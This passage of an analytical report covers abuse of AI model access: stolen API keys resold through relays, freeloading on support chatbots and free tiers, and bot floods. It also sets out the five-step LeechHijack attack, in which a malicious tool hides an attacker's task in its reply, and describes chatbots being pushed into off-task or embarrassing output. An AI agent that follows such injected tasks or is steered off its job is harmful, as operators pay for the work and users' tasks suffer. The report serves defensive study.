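| Full disk | Failed downloads or an unresponsive agent | Deleting the stored files | Uncertainty about who stored them |
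| Endless loop | Many calls with no new result | Stopping the task | A larger bill and unfinished work |
| Planted document | Perhaps none | Removing the document | Similar documents for other questions |
| Triggered safety filter | Repeated refusals for one user | Removing the added text or retraining the filter | Users who have given up |
| Blocking message | Agents repeating the same text | Stopping the group and clearing the message | Saved copies that could start it again |

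## Stolen keys, exposed servers and the resale of model access

Someone who steals an operator's API key can run any model the account can reach, or sell that access to others. If an owner leaves a model server open to the internet, attackers can do much the same without a key.

The cloud security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in May 2024. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* describes attackers who stole cloud credentials from a server running outdated web software, then used them to target ten hosted model services. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim $46,000 a day. In September 2024, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for the most advanced models of the time, such as Claude 3 Opus. Investigators have since found real bills of that size.

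### From a leaked key to a paying customer

Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident in code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Attackers also get them through phishing, or with malware that copies passwords and keys from infected computers. The security company Wiz analysed the secrets taken by such malware and found that 46% were Amazon cloud credentials, 13% were Google Cloud credentials and about 5% were keys for AI platforms, mostly OpenAI's, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026). The 5% understates the risk, because Amazon and Google also sell access to models, and a general cloud credential may be enough to use them.

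A company can receive a large AI bill without having deployed any AI. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several incidents Google investigated, the intruder switched on the cloud provider's model services, which the victim had never enabled.

Thieves then check which keys work and what those keys give access to. According to O RLY CYBER (2026), a security news account summarising research by the monitoring company Datadog, their tools look up the available models and send a very short test message, and some also check how much credit the account has. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a script that tested stolen Amazon keys before a person explored the account in a web browser.

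These checks can start almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment that placed decoy Amazon credentials on decoy servers. Over six days, one operator using six rented machines stole 53 of the credentials and tried each one on Amazon's cheapest text model within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator disguised many of the visits as traffic from well-known AI companies' web crawlers.

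A thief can use a working key or supply it to a relay, a service that passes customers' requests through other people's model accounts. Unit 42 calls these services transfer stations, and Google calls them LLM Mixers. The relay's software spreads requests across a pool of keys, hides where the requests come from and tracks what each customer owes. Customers buy credit from the relay and needn't see the stolen keys. Many relays advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces, and Unit 42 attributes the demand to high prices and providers' restrictions on where people can use their models.

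The thief and the relay's owner are often different people. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google has begun to see some groups specialise in breaking into companies while others make money from the access. This lets someone with no hacking skills run a relay or buy from one.

### What investigators saw in 2026

Pillar Security, a company that protects AI systems, set up decoy servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Automated scanners searched the internet for exposed model servers and MCP servers. Computers linked to a commercial relay tested the servers, typically two to eight hours after the scans. The relay offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, and accepted PayPal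 and cryptocurrency.

Cohen and Fogel named the campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The delay between scanning and testing suggests that the relay was using scan results but doesn't prove that the scanners worked for the relay. The 35,000 sessions may also include unrelated attacks. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for exposed MCP servers, probably as a way into companies' internal systems. Decoys are good for measuring how often attackers look for exposed servers, but they can't show how many real owners lost money.

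In CrowdStrike's May 2026 case, mentioned earlier, the intruder had a long-term cloud key that didn't at first give access to the models. According to Shivam, the intruder then obtained temporary credentials, gained wider permissions and completed the provider's requirements for model access. The two-minute burst of requests followed, averaging about 1,700 a second before the provider slowed it down. The intruder also sent small requests to check that the service was still available, which would fit someone reselling access.

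Unit 42 investigated cases in which thieves added exposed credentials to a relay within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November by Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, is the largest collection of cases. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Some were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and charges at some reached $1 million before they cut off the intruder, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

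| Source | What it observed | Main figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar Security | Attacks on its own decoy servers | 35,000 sessions in about 36 days | Losses by real victims |
| CrowdStrike | One intrusion into a cloud account | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | The bill |
| Unit 42 | Thefts it helped victims investigate | Nearly $1 million in charges | Thefts that victims handled alone |
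| Google and Mandiant | Thefts Mandiant helped victims investigate | Over $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total | Thefts that victims handled alone |

All of these companies sell protection against this kind of theft, as do Sysdig, Wiz, Datadog and Entro. That gives them a reason to publish their most alarming figures, even if those figures are accurate. Victims are also more likely to call in investigators after a large loss than a small one. The figures are therefore good evidence of how large a loss can be, but not of the typical loss or the number of victims.

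### What $60 a month buys

One relay in Google's report sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that someone supplying this relay with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. This works out at:

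$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call

$60 ÷ $2 = 30 calls

At list prices, a customer on the $60 plan would therefore use up the monthly fee after about 30 such calls. A coding agent can make that many in one complex task.

Two dollars is a lot for one call. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, it would buy 500,000 input tokens or 100,000 output tokens. Acme's insurance quote took two calls and cost about four cents. The relay's customers may have been running coding agents with very long contexts on expensive models, but the estimate may also be too high. Sugue doesn't say that the 500,000 calls produced the whole bill. If the thief kept using the account after the eight hours, the average cost per call was lower.

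Unit 42's figures suggest that ordinary relay traffic costs much less, roughly one cent a call. Unit 42 reports that relays can make tens of millions of calls a day, resulting in hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. The table shows how much difference the lower cost makes.

| | At $2 a call | At 1 cent a call |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that use up a $60 fee | 30 | 6,000 |
| Cost of 200,000 calls, as in CrowdStrike's case | $400,000 | $2,000 |

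The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to a victim's loss. CrowdStrike did not report the bill in its case, and at these two prices it could be anywhere from the cost of a laptop to the cost of a house.

Google believes the $60 relay can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, since an unlimited plan can be profitable if most subscribers hardly use it. The victim's bill is better evidence. The relay also announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys.

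The relay usually gains much less than the victim loses. A relay that sold $1 million of usage at Pillar's reported discounts would take in $400,000 to $600,000. A relay that charged $60 a month would need almost 17,000 subscribers to collect $1 million in a month. But the relay pays little or nothing for the calls, so it can profit even at very low prices and has no reason to discourage customers from wasting tokens.

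In Google's case, the victim's bill reached $1 million in eight hours, or $125,000 an hour. Acme's quota for Opus 5.5 would limit a thief to $960 an hour, so the victim must have had a far larger quota, or separate quotas for many models or regions. A company that asks for a higher quota to handle its busiest day also increases what a thief can spend on any day.

### What buyers do with the access

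Many of the buyers are developers who want cheap access to good models, according to Unit 42. Some may not realise that the keys are stolen. Buyers also take a risk, because a relay can substitute a weaker model for the one they paid for, or search their conversations for sensitive data such as company code and passwords.

Other buyers can't get access legitimately. In its 2024 research, Sysdig found that thieves were selling to people providers had banned and to customers in sanctioned countries. Permiso, another security company, set up a decoy Amazon account and found that hijackers used it to run jailbroken chatbots, which have been manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. SoS-VO's *'LLM Hijacking' of Cloud Infrastructure Uncovered by Researchers* summarises the experiment.

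Some people use stolen access to build their own models. Unit 42 warns that states competing in AI can collect answers from the best models through relays and train their own models on those answers at a fraction of the normal cost, but it doesn't give an example or estimate how common this is. Sysdig found a more direct method in a November 2025 intrusion, where the attacker started machines with graphics processors in the victim's account to train a model. The attacker had found credentials in publicly readable cloud storage and taken over 19 identities in the account, and also used its model service. A cap on model calls wouldn't have limited spending on the training machines.

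Stolen access can also support attacks on other people. In a case Sysdig reported in June 2026, an attacker used a model on an exposed server to run attack software. The server's owner lost computing power, but the software's targets could have lost much more. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told Sugue that securing company accounts would help protect everyone from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Stolen access also helps hide the attacker, because a provider that traces the requests will first reach the victim's account.

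Victims often can't find out what the buyers did. Amazon records the text of requests and replies only if the customer turns logging on. According to Amazon's catalogue of attacks on its cloud, intruders seldom turn it on when they start using models in an account that had no AI applications before. The victim then has a bill and a count of requests, but no record of what the requests contained.

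The theft can disrupt the victim's own agents too. Markovic describes an attacker who registered a web address resembling one of a company's internal systems and used it to route the company's model access to a relay, whose customers used up the company's quotas. A provider might also suspend an account whose requests break its rules, which would stop the operator's legitimate agents.

### Microsoft's action against Storm-2139

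In January 2025, Microsoft announced legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to *LLMjacking*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, the group had industrialised the theft of model access across services from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

Microsoft alleged that the group collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, altered what the AI services would do and resold the access. The group also gave buyers instructions for making forbidden content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. A US court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft publicly named four alleged members, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

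The seizure disrupted this group but not the wider trade, since the relays that Pillar and Google describe were operating in 2026. A relay's owner can set up a new website with freely available software and buy more keys. Victims are also unlikely to recover much money through the courts, because the defendants are in four places.

### Who pays the bill

The account holder normally pays for the stolen usage. A provider can't easily distinguish a thief from a customer when both use a valid key, and the computing costs the provider money in either case. Unit 42 reports that victims have very few ways to recover the charges, which could bankrupt a small business.

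AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Amazon responds to incidents in the model service itself, while customers respond to incidents on their own side. A key that a customer's employee published on GitHub would normally be the customer's responsibility. The rule doesn't determine who must pay for an incident, but it leaves the customer with a weak case for a refund. The provider may still choose to waive some of the charge.

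A thief can take only the remaining balance from an operator that buys credit in advance, unless the account automatically buys more, but an operator that pays in arrears has no such protection. Unit 42 argues that many providers set no limit on an account's total use because they don't want to interrupt customers' work. This helps a customer with an unexpectedly busy day, but it also leaves the customer to pay for any stolen use.

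If an exposed server runs an open model on the owner's own machines, there is no charge per token, and the owner loses electricity and capacity instead. The owner may never receive an unusual bill and may notice nothing except slow replies. Pillar warns that victims pay full retail price for stolen usage, but this applies only if the exposed server passes requests on to a paid service.

### Protecting keys and servers

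An operator can limit the damage by replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire, for example after an hour, as Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, and Unit 42 both recommend. This should be practical for many companies, since most legitimate uses of Amazon's model service already rely on short-lived credentials, according to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*. The intruder in CrowdStrike's case had a long-term key. In a case from the security company Fortinet, attackers used an administrator's leaked long-term key to subscribe to AI models and run up charges, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*.

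Expiry limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. A thief who tries a key within ten seconds has almost the whole hour left. At the rate in Google's largest case, that hour would cost $125,000. Expiry also fails if the thief can create new credentials. Google found intruders who used stolen permissions to do this, and one who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page. The operator therefore also has to restrict who can issue credentials.

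Network restrictions are probably the best defence against resale. The operator sets the key to work only from its own network, so a relay can't use a stolen copy from elsewhere. Unit 42 recommends this where providers offer it. It can be inconvenient for employees who travel and for operators whose software runs in several clouds. It doesn't help if the intruder can change the restriction or send the relay's traffic through the operator's own systems.

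Companies can scan their code for keys before and after publishing it. Scanning afterwards is often too late, since thieves may use a key within seconds, and finding a leak helps only if somebody cancels the key. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the leaked credentials researchers tested still worked. Each of the 768 keys gave full control of an account, and 526 belonged to the account's root user, which has every permission. An operator that finds a leaked key should cancel it before investigating.

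The decoy credentials that hrbrmstr used can also serve as an alarm. An operator can leave a fake key where a thief would look for a real one and receive an alert when someone tries it. No employee has a reason to use the fake key, so false alarms should be rare. An alert doesn't stop the thief from using any real keys taken at the same time, but the operator will know to cancel them.

Alerts based only on cost can miss the early stages of a theft. One group in Google's report tested keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. Elastic looks for a long-term key being used to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. Entro suggests watching for a key that belongs to software but suddenly appears in a web browser. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of model services as a critical incident, which would catch intruders before they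 had spent much. It also recommends limiting each key to the models it needs and setting spending caps, which work even if the theft goes unnoticed.

Extra login checks, such as a code or a physical security key, protect the accounts that people use to create API keys, but not a session that has already passed the check. In one of Google's cases, attackers set up a fake page for joining a group of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data from a logged-in session. This gave the attackers access without a password or a second check. Shorter sessions would give attackers less time, but employees would have to log in more often.

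Exposed servers are easier to protect. Cohen and Fogel advise owners to require a login on every model server and to keep MCP servers off the public internet. They expect the login to stop opportunistic attacks by relays, which look for the easiest targets. Test servers need the same protection because attackers search for them too.

A larger company can also keep its provider keys in a gateway, a central server through which all its agents call models. Each agent then has its own identity, and programmers never handle the provider's key. Unit 42 recommends this arrangement, and Palo Alto Networks sells such a gateway. The gateway makes unusual use easier to trace to one agent, but it also becomes a valuable target because it holds all the keys. Google expects criminals to look for flaws in such software, so the company has to keep its gateway patched and closed to the public internet.

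## Getting free work from an agent without stealing a key

An operator can keep its keys safe and still pay for work its agent does for strangers. Some attackers use a public chatbot as a general-purpose model. Others pool the free allowances that AI companies give to casual users. Researchers have also shown how a tool's supplier could add its own work to an agent's task and collect the answers.

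### Turning a support chatbot into a model service

The model behind a support chat can usually do much more than the operator wants it to do. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that people were getting Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) says that reporters at the trade publication CIO.com then did the same. The examples people shared included a short computer program and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

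A single request like this costs little. Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted in the same article, says an ordinary support exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000, which Kale calls roughly a tenfold increase in cost. The proportional increase is smaller for an agent with long instructions, because the operator pays to process them with every request. On the illustrative figures for Acme, the fictional car insurer, a question about opening hours might use 3,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, costing 1.3 cents. A 2,000-token program would cost 5.2 cents, four times as much. If 5% of visitors asked for programs, they would account for about 17% of the bill.

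A programmer can make a coding agent use a company's chatbot as its model, so that the chatbot's operator pays for every call. This takes an adapter, a program that accepts requests in the format coding tools normally send to OpenAI or Anthropic, passes the text to the chatbot as if a customer had typed it, and converts the reply back. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubts that many people will bother using company chatbots for free work, since they could use a free ChatGPT account instead. That is a fair point about someone typing questions by hand, but it applies less to a coding agent connected through an adapter.

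Chipotlai Max let people get free coding work from Pepper, the chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers noticed in March 2026 that Pepper could write code as well as take burrito orders. Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper exchanged messages with its server and wrote an adapter. Rob Dezendorf built the connection into OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, added Chipotle's colours and published the result on GitHub. He also gave instructions for doing the same with other companies' chatbots, including those of Lowe's and Expedia. By early June, 824 GitHub users had starred the project, and Chipotle had changed Pepper to block the adapter but had not sued.

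Chipotle's public account is hard to reconcile with this. In April, a company spokesperson told CIO.com that the viral post showing Pepper writing code was "Photoshopped", and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor had the ability to code. The spokesperson didn't answer follow-up questions. But two weeks earlier, CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) had reported that Chipotle had stopped Pepper from answering irrelevant questions. The spokesperson may have been right about the picture, but if Pepper couldn't write code, the adapter would have been useless and Chipotle would have had little reason to block it. The reports give no figure for what the episode cost Chipotle.

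### The attack on Vercel's documentation assistant

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and software, has published figures for an attack on its own agent, which answers questions about its documentation. On 12 April 2026, traffic to the agent rose to about ten times its normal level and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and Vercel calculates that the peak rate would have cost more than $10,000 a day. This gives the approximate cost of a call:

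1,300 requests × 1,440 minutes = 1,872,000 requests a day

$10,000 ÷ 1,872,000 = $0.0053 a request

Each call therefore cost about half a cent. The $10,000 figure is what a full day at the peak rate would have cost, not what Vercel lost. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of bot requests over two days and blocked many of them. If the agent had answered 300,000, they would have cost about $1,600. Vercel also warns that one prompt to an agent can cost $2, but that is almost 400 times the cost of a call in this attack.

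Vercel's limits on requests from each internet address didn't help, because the attackers used residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. If they had used 5,000 addresses, each would have sent only one request about every four minutes. A limit low enough to stop that would also have blocked people reading the documentation and asking questions.

Vercel argues that logins fail for a similar reason, because attackers can register as many throwaway accounts as they need and each one passes the check. An attacker who resells the access doesn't need an account for each customer, because the customers log in to the adapter and the operator sees only the adapter's accounts.

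### Checking every request

Vercel therefore recommends checking every request to the model for signs that a bot sent it. It sells a product for this, BotID, which runs in visitors' browsers without showing them a puzzle.

Checking every call, rather than only the start of a session, can make it unprofitable to resell stolen calls. Vercel thinks a reseller can make a good profit at 5% to 10% of the list price, so a call listed at half a cent would resell for at most 0.05 cents. Suppose passing a check costs the attacker one cent. A single check at the start of a 1,000-call session adds only 0.001 cents to the cost of each call. If the operator checks every call, the attacker spends a cent on each one and can resell it for at most 0.05 cents.

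Checking every call works less well when the calls are expensive. A stolen $2 call could sell for 20 cents, so an attacker could pay a cent to pass each check and still make a large profit. Vercel claims that defeating a check on every call isn't worthwhile even at high model prices. That would be true only if passing the check cost more than the call could sell for, and Vercel gives no figure for the cost of getting past BotID.

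The results from April are encouraging. BotID blocked more than 10,000 requests in the first minutes, and traffic was back to normal within a day. But these figures come from Vercel, which sells BotID, and Vercel doesn't report how many bot requests got through, how many real readers BotID turned away, or how it compares with other products. The argument for checking more than once per session is sound regardless of the vendor.

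An operator can also make its agent less useful to freeloaders. Vercel considers public playgrounds the most exposed, because visitors control the prompt and often choose the model too. Support agents with fixed instructions are less exposed, although attackers have found easy ways around the instructions. Ian Jacobs of Opus Research, quoted by CX Foundation, advises operators to limit the subjects an agent can handle through the product itself as well as through its instructions.

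Acme could do this by having a second, cheaper model judge whether each message concerns car insurance. This model would sometimes reject a genuine question, and each check would add cost and delay. Gary Longsine of Intrinsic Security suggests running the check at the same time as the main model to reduce the delay. Acme would still pay for answers it threw away, but freeloaders would get nothing and might soon leave.

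### Repackaging free allowances

Many AI companies let people use a model for free on a website or in an app, up to a limit. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied software that turns this free access into an API that any program can use. They call this practice LLM service freeloading. The victims are mostly the AI companies that run the free products.

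The researchers began with 100 GitHub projects, of which 76 turned out to be freeloading software. They searched for more using the features these projects shared, and narrowed the results in stages.

| Stage | Projects remaining |
|---|---|
| GitHub search using 24 phrases | 5,181 |
| Lists and tutorials removed | 5,032 |
| Accepts requests in a standard API format | 1,216 |
| Sends them to a model service and returns the answers | 767 |
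| Uses access that the service offers free | 510 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 507 |

Adding the first 76 projects and removing duplicates brought the total to 513. The researchers also checked 100 of the rejected projects and found two that belonged in the set. If the other rejects are similar, the search missed about 90.

The 513 projects contain 1,588 paths to 64 services. A path is a route a request can take through a project's code to a service. Many differ only in small details, and grouping similar ones leaves 682. The most common targets were the free websites of DeepSeek (105 projects), Gemini (86), Qwen (57) and ChatGPT (37).

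On 83% of the paths, the software sends the same kind of web request as the service's own page or app. On most of the others, it operates a real browser. On 304 paths (19%), the software can choose between several accounts. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, gives each free user 50 credits a month, so a person with 20 accounts would have 1,000. A limit on each account wouldn't reveal the problem, because no account exceeds its allowance.

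The study is also relevant to Vercel's advice because, on 195 paths, the software includes code for handling access challenges, the tests that sites use to keep bots out. Hou and colleagues didn't measure how often this code succeeds or what it costs to run, but its presence shows that freeloaders already expect such tests.

Of the 513 projects, 477 (93.0%) were created in 2026. The number of new projects rose from 41 in July to 91 in September, then was 84 in October. The practice is probably growing quickly, but the 93% may overstate how new it is. A project qualified only if its target still offered free access, so software written for offers that have since ended would not have been counted.

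Most of the projects are also obscure. The median project had one star on GitHub, while the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars. The researchers could follow 199 projects for three months after the month of their creation, and 110 of these received no further changes. The study measures how much freeloading software exists but has no figures for how many requests the software sends or what they cost the services.

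### Where breach of terms ends and theft begins

Hou and colleagues found the terms of use for 62 of the 64 services. Fifty-eight of them explicitly prohibit at least one practice involved in freeloading. The table also counts services that restrict a practice only in some circumstances, such as commercial resale.

| Practice | Services that prohibit or restrict it |
|---|---|
| Using the service through automated software | 57 |
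| Passing the service on to other people | 50 |
| Getting round usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Using several accounts or claiming free offers repeatedly | 35 |

The researchers chose the projects by how their code works and examined the services' terms separately, so the terms may permit a few of them. Some services' terms are partly unclear on this. The terms for Z.ai's chatbot, for example, don't mention redistribution, but they prohibit automated access, which a relay would normally need.

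Breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily a crime. The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers. Lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo thought it highly unlikely that Chipotlai Max broke this law, because Pepper was open to the public and nobody had to guess a password. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, compared it to taking too many free samples of cheese at a supermarket.

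Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that Chipotle might have a claim for breach of its terms, but would find its losses hard to quantify. Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation to copy the method, which is evidence of intent and increases the number of companies that could sue. Dezendorf called the project "definitely not legal".

The case for calling something theft gets stronger as the user deceives the service more. Asking Rufus for a recipe deceives nobody, but opening 20 accounts to collect 20 allowances means pretending to be 20 customers. Starting free trials with invalid payment details looks like ordinary fraud, and using another person's login is unauthorised access even if the account is free. The same software can often work with any of these accounts, so its code alone doesn't show whether the person running it is stealing.

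Reselling the access makes an innocent explanation less likely. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes Poison Claude, a relay that sells cheap access to Anthropic's models, which it gets by hoarding the $100 bonus credits that Amazon's cloud business gives away. A relay that collected 1,000 of these credits would have $100,000 of computing to sell without stealing a key. Hou and colleagues cite a similar case at Kilo Code, a coding-tool company, where attackers opened thousands of accounts to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or used them to serve paying customers.

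Companies can make free offers harder to abuse by asking for a phone number or payment card, but this puts off some honest customers. They can also reduce the free allowance, which makes each fake account worth less to an attacker but makes the free product less useful to everyone.

### Hiding extra work in a tool's reply

A tool's supplier can get work from an agent that it has no other way to reach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, designed an MCP tool that does its advertised job and sometimes gives the agent an additional task. (This is a separate study from *Persistent Billable State*, whose padded replies only raise the bill.)

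In normal use, the tool returns an honest result. When its hidden function activates, the attack has five steps:

1. The tool does the job the agent requested, but keeps the result.
2. It fetches a task from the attacker's server and returns that to the agent instead.
3. The agent treats the task as part of its work and solves it.
4. The agent calls the tool again, and the input to this call contains the solution.
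5. The tool sends the solution to the attacker and gives the agent the result it kept earlier.

The agent can then finish the user's task. The attacker doesn't need to break into the host or get extra permissions, because the tool only receives input, returns text and uses the internet, as many legitimate tools do. The tool can activate after a certain number of calls, for example, or when its input contains a particular word, or the attacker could leave it dormant until many people have installed it.

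Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four models and several kinds of agent. The users' tasks came from two standard sets of difficult questions, and the attacker's tasks were multiple-choice questions from a third set, MMLU. The table gives average results for GAIA, one of the two sets of user tasks, with all the models running in the same agent software.

| Model | Tokens per user task, honest tool | Tokens per user task, LeechHijack | Tokens for one extra task | Extra questions answered correctly | Model's published score on such questions |
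|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 113,906 | 123,627 | 8,888 | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50,280 | 45,335 | 5,149 | 65% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 45,420 | 56,308 | 5,919 | 76% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78,106 | 71,965 | 5,994 | 44% | 83% |

The abstract of *LeechHijack* gives an average success rate of 77.25%, but that figure covers only DeepSeek, across three agent set-ups and both sets of user tasks. The other three models scored between 44% and 76%. Random guessing would get about 25% of four-option questions right.

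The abstract also reports a resource overhead of 18.62%, which compares the tokens used for one extra task with those used for an ordinary user task. It is not the increase in the total bill. In the table, the total rose by 9% for DeepSeek and 24% for GPT-4o, but fell for Qwen and Gemini. The hijacked agents sometimes took a different, shorter route through the user's task. Token use also varies a lot between normal runs, which helps hide the attack. With browser tools, an attacker could add up to eight extra tasks before token use left its normal range.

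Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves the agent's main work intact, which is roughly true on average. But accuracy rose under attack for some groups of tasks, and in the worst case an agent's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 37.5%. A user might notice a drop that large, but probably wouldn't suspect the tool.

### Whether the stolen work is worth having

An extra task typically used more than 6,000 tokens, mostly because the host also sent the user's accumulated context. Most of those tokens don't benefit the attacker. Asking the same question directly might take 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens. The table shows the cost of 10,000 questions at Opus 5.5's rates of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, treating all 6,000 tokens of the extra task as uncached input.

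| | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Victims' cost through LeechHijack | $240 |
| Attacker's cost of asking Opus 5.5 directly | $68 |
| Attacker's cost of asking GPT-5.6 Luna directly | $4 |

The attacker therefore saves at most $68, or $4 if the small model is good enough. To do so, the attacker has to build a useful tool, persuade people to install it, run a server and accept more wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending each question to several victims and taking the most common answer. If errors were independent, the majority of three answers would be right about 87% of the time, up from 77%. But the attacker would need 30,000 hijacked tasks to answer 10,000 questions, and the model is likely to make the same mistake each time on a hard question.

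On these results, the attack isn't worth the effort as a way to save money. A thief with a stolen key can send any request and get an immediate answer, whereas an attacker using LeechHijack has to wait until somebody uses the tool. The researchers didn't test complex tasks and expect a lower success rate on them. The attack might suit someone who already controls a very popular tool and wants a large amount of simple text, or who can't get legitimate access to a good model. The models in the experiment are old by late 2026, and newer ones might do the extra work better or ignore it more often.

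### Detecting the extra task

Two programs that scan MCP tools for security flaws failed to find the hidden function. One gave the benign and malicious versions the same 13 warnings. The other gave a single warning, about the wording of a calculator's harmless description. A scanner can't examine a tool's code if the tool runs on the supplier's server.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model read the complete record of each finished task. When asked whether the record showed a backdoor attack, the model caught 61% of the attacked runs and wrongly flagged about 5% of the honest ones. It caught 96% of the attacked runs for one simple agent but only about 39% for a more complicated one. When asked more generally whether the agent had strayed from its task, the model caught almost every attack but also flagged 81% of honest runs.

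Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be a burden if attacks were rare. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 runs, of which 100 involve an attack. The first question would catch 61 attacks and produce about 485 false alarms, so only one alert in nine would be real. The operator would also pay for the second model to read every record. Checking only a sample of runs might be enough to find a malicious tool that activates often, and removing the tool would stop all its future attacks.

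Checking the format of replies takes fewer resources. If a calculator should return one number, the host can reject any reply that contains anything else, including an exam question. The researchers didn't test this, and it wouldn't work for a search tool whose legitimate replies contain free text. The host could also check what the agent sends to the tool, since a calculator shouldn't receive an answer to a history question.

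### Mining cryptocurrency on an agent's machine

Some agents can run programs as well as call a model, so the computing power of the machine they run on is also worth stealing. An attacker who controls the machine can mine cryptocurrency without needing the model. Mining means doing huge numbers of repetitive calculations to earn digital money.

The attacker in the mining case from CrowdStrike's 2026 report targeted the server software itself, so the case isn't evidence that outsiders can persuade an agent to install a miner. The machine's owner would suffer the same loss from either kind of attack.

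The operator has to limit the machine, because a cap on model spending wouldn't limit this loss. The operator can run each task in an environment that the host deletes afterwards, with a maximum running time and a fixed share of the processor. It can also block connections to addresses the agent doesn't need, since a miner normally has to report its results over the internet. These limits are easy to set for an agent that runs short calculations. But a coding agent may need hours of heavy processing and access to many outside sites, so its operator has to allow much of what a miner would use.

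## Making an agent embarrass its operator

A request for free programming help becomes an attack on the operator's reputation if the user publishes the reply. In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He asked the site's chatbot to write a short program, and it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White only wanted to see how general the chatbot was, but people mocked the dealer after he posted screenshots.

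An attacker who wants to embarrass an operator needs an audience, unlike one engaged in ordinary misuse, who wants to use the output. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how US government investigators got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for violent attacks. A criminal could use such plans without showing them to anyone, but a rude poem about a parcel company does no damage until people read it.

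Output can embarrass an operator without being dangerous. A poem, an offer to sell a car for a dollar and a recommendation of a rival's product have all done so, and a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to block any of them.

### From the reply to the public

The attacker has to elicit the output, capture it, publish it and have the public attribute it to the operator. The attack can fail at any of these steps.

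An attempt fails if the model refuses or a filter blocks the reply, but the attacker can keep trying. Fullpath, which supplied the dealer's chatbot, counted 3,000 attempts to make it produce something silly. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023), who runs Fullpath, says 99% of attempts failed and presents this as a success, but that rate still implies about 30 silly replies.

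If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. To keep that chance below 5% over 3,000 attempts, the operator could let through at most about one attempt in 58,000.

An attacker can capture a private chat with a screenshot, though other people may doubt that the screenshot is genuine. If the agent posts in public, anyone can save a copy before the operator deletes the post.

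How far an embarrassing reply spreads depends largely on luck. White's screenshots got thousands of likes and reposts on the social network Mastodon, but went viral on X only after someone else copied them there. Most of the other silly replies probably reached very few people. The operator may have some time to react. Fullpath received an automatic alert about unusual traffic the day after White's chat, moments before an employee found a post about it.

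A screenshot of an embarrassing reply is usually easy to attribute to the operator because the chat window carries the operator's name. The attribution fails if the operator can show that the screenshot is fake. The public may also blame other companies. Business Insider approached the dealer, Fullpath and General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, about the same chatbot.

### Talking an agent into it

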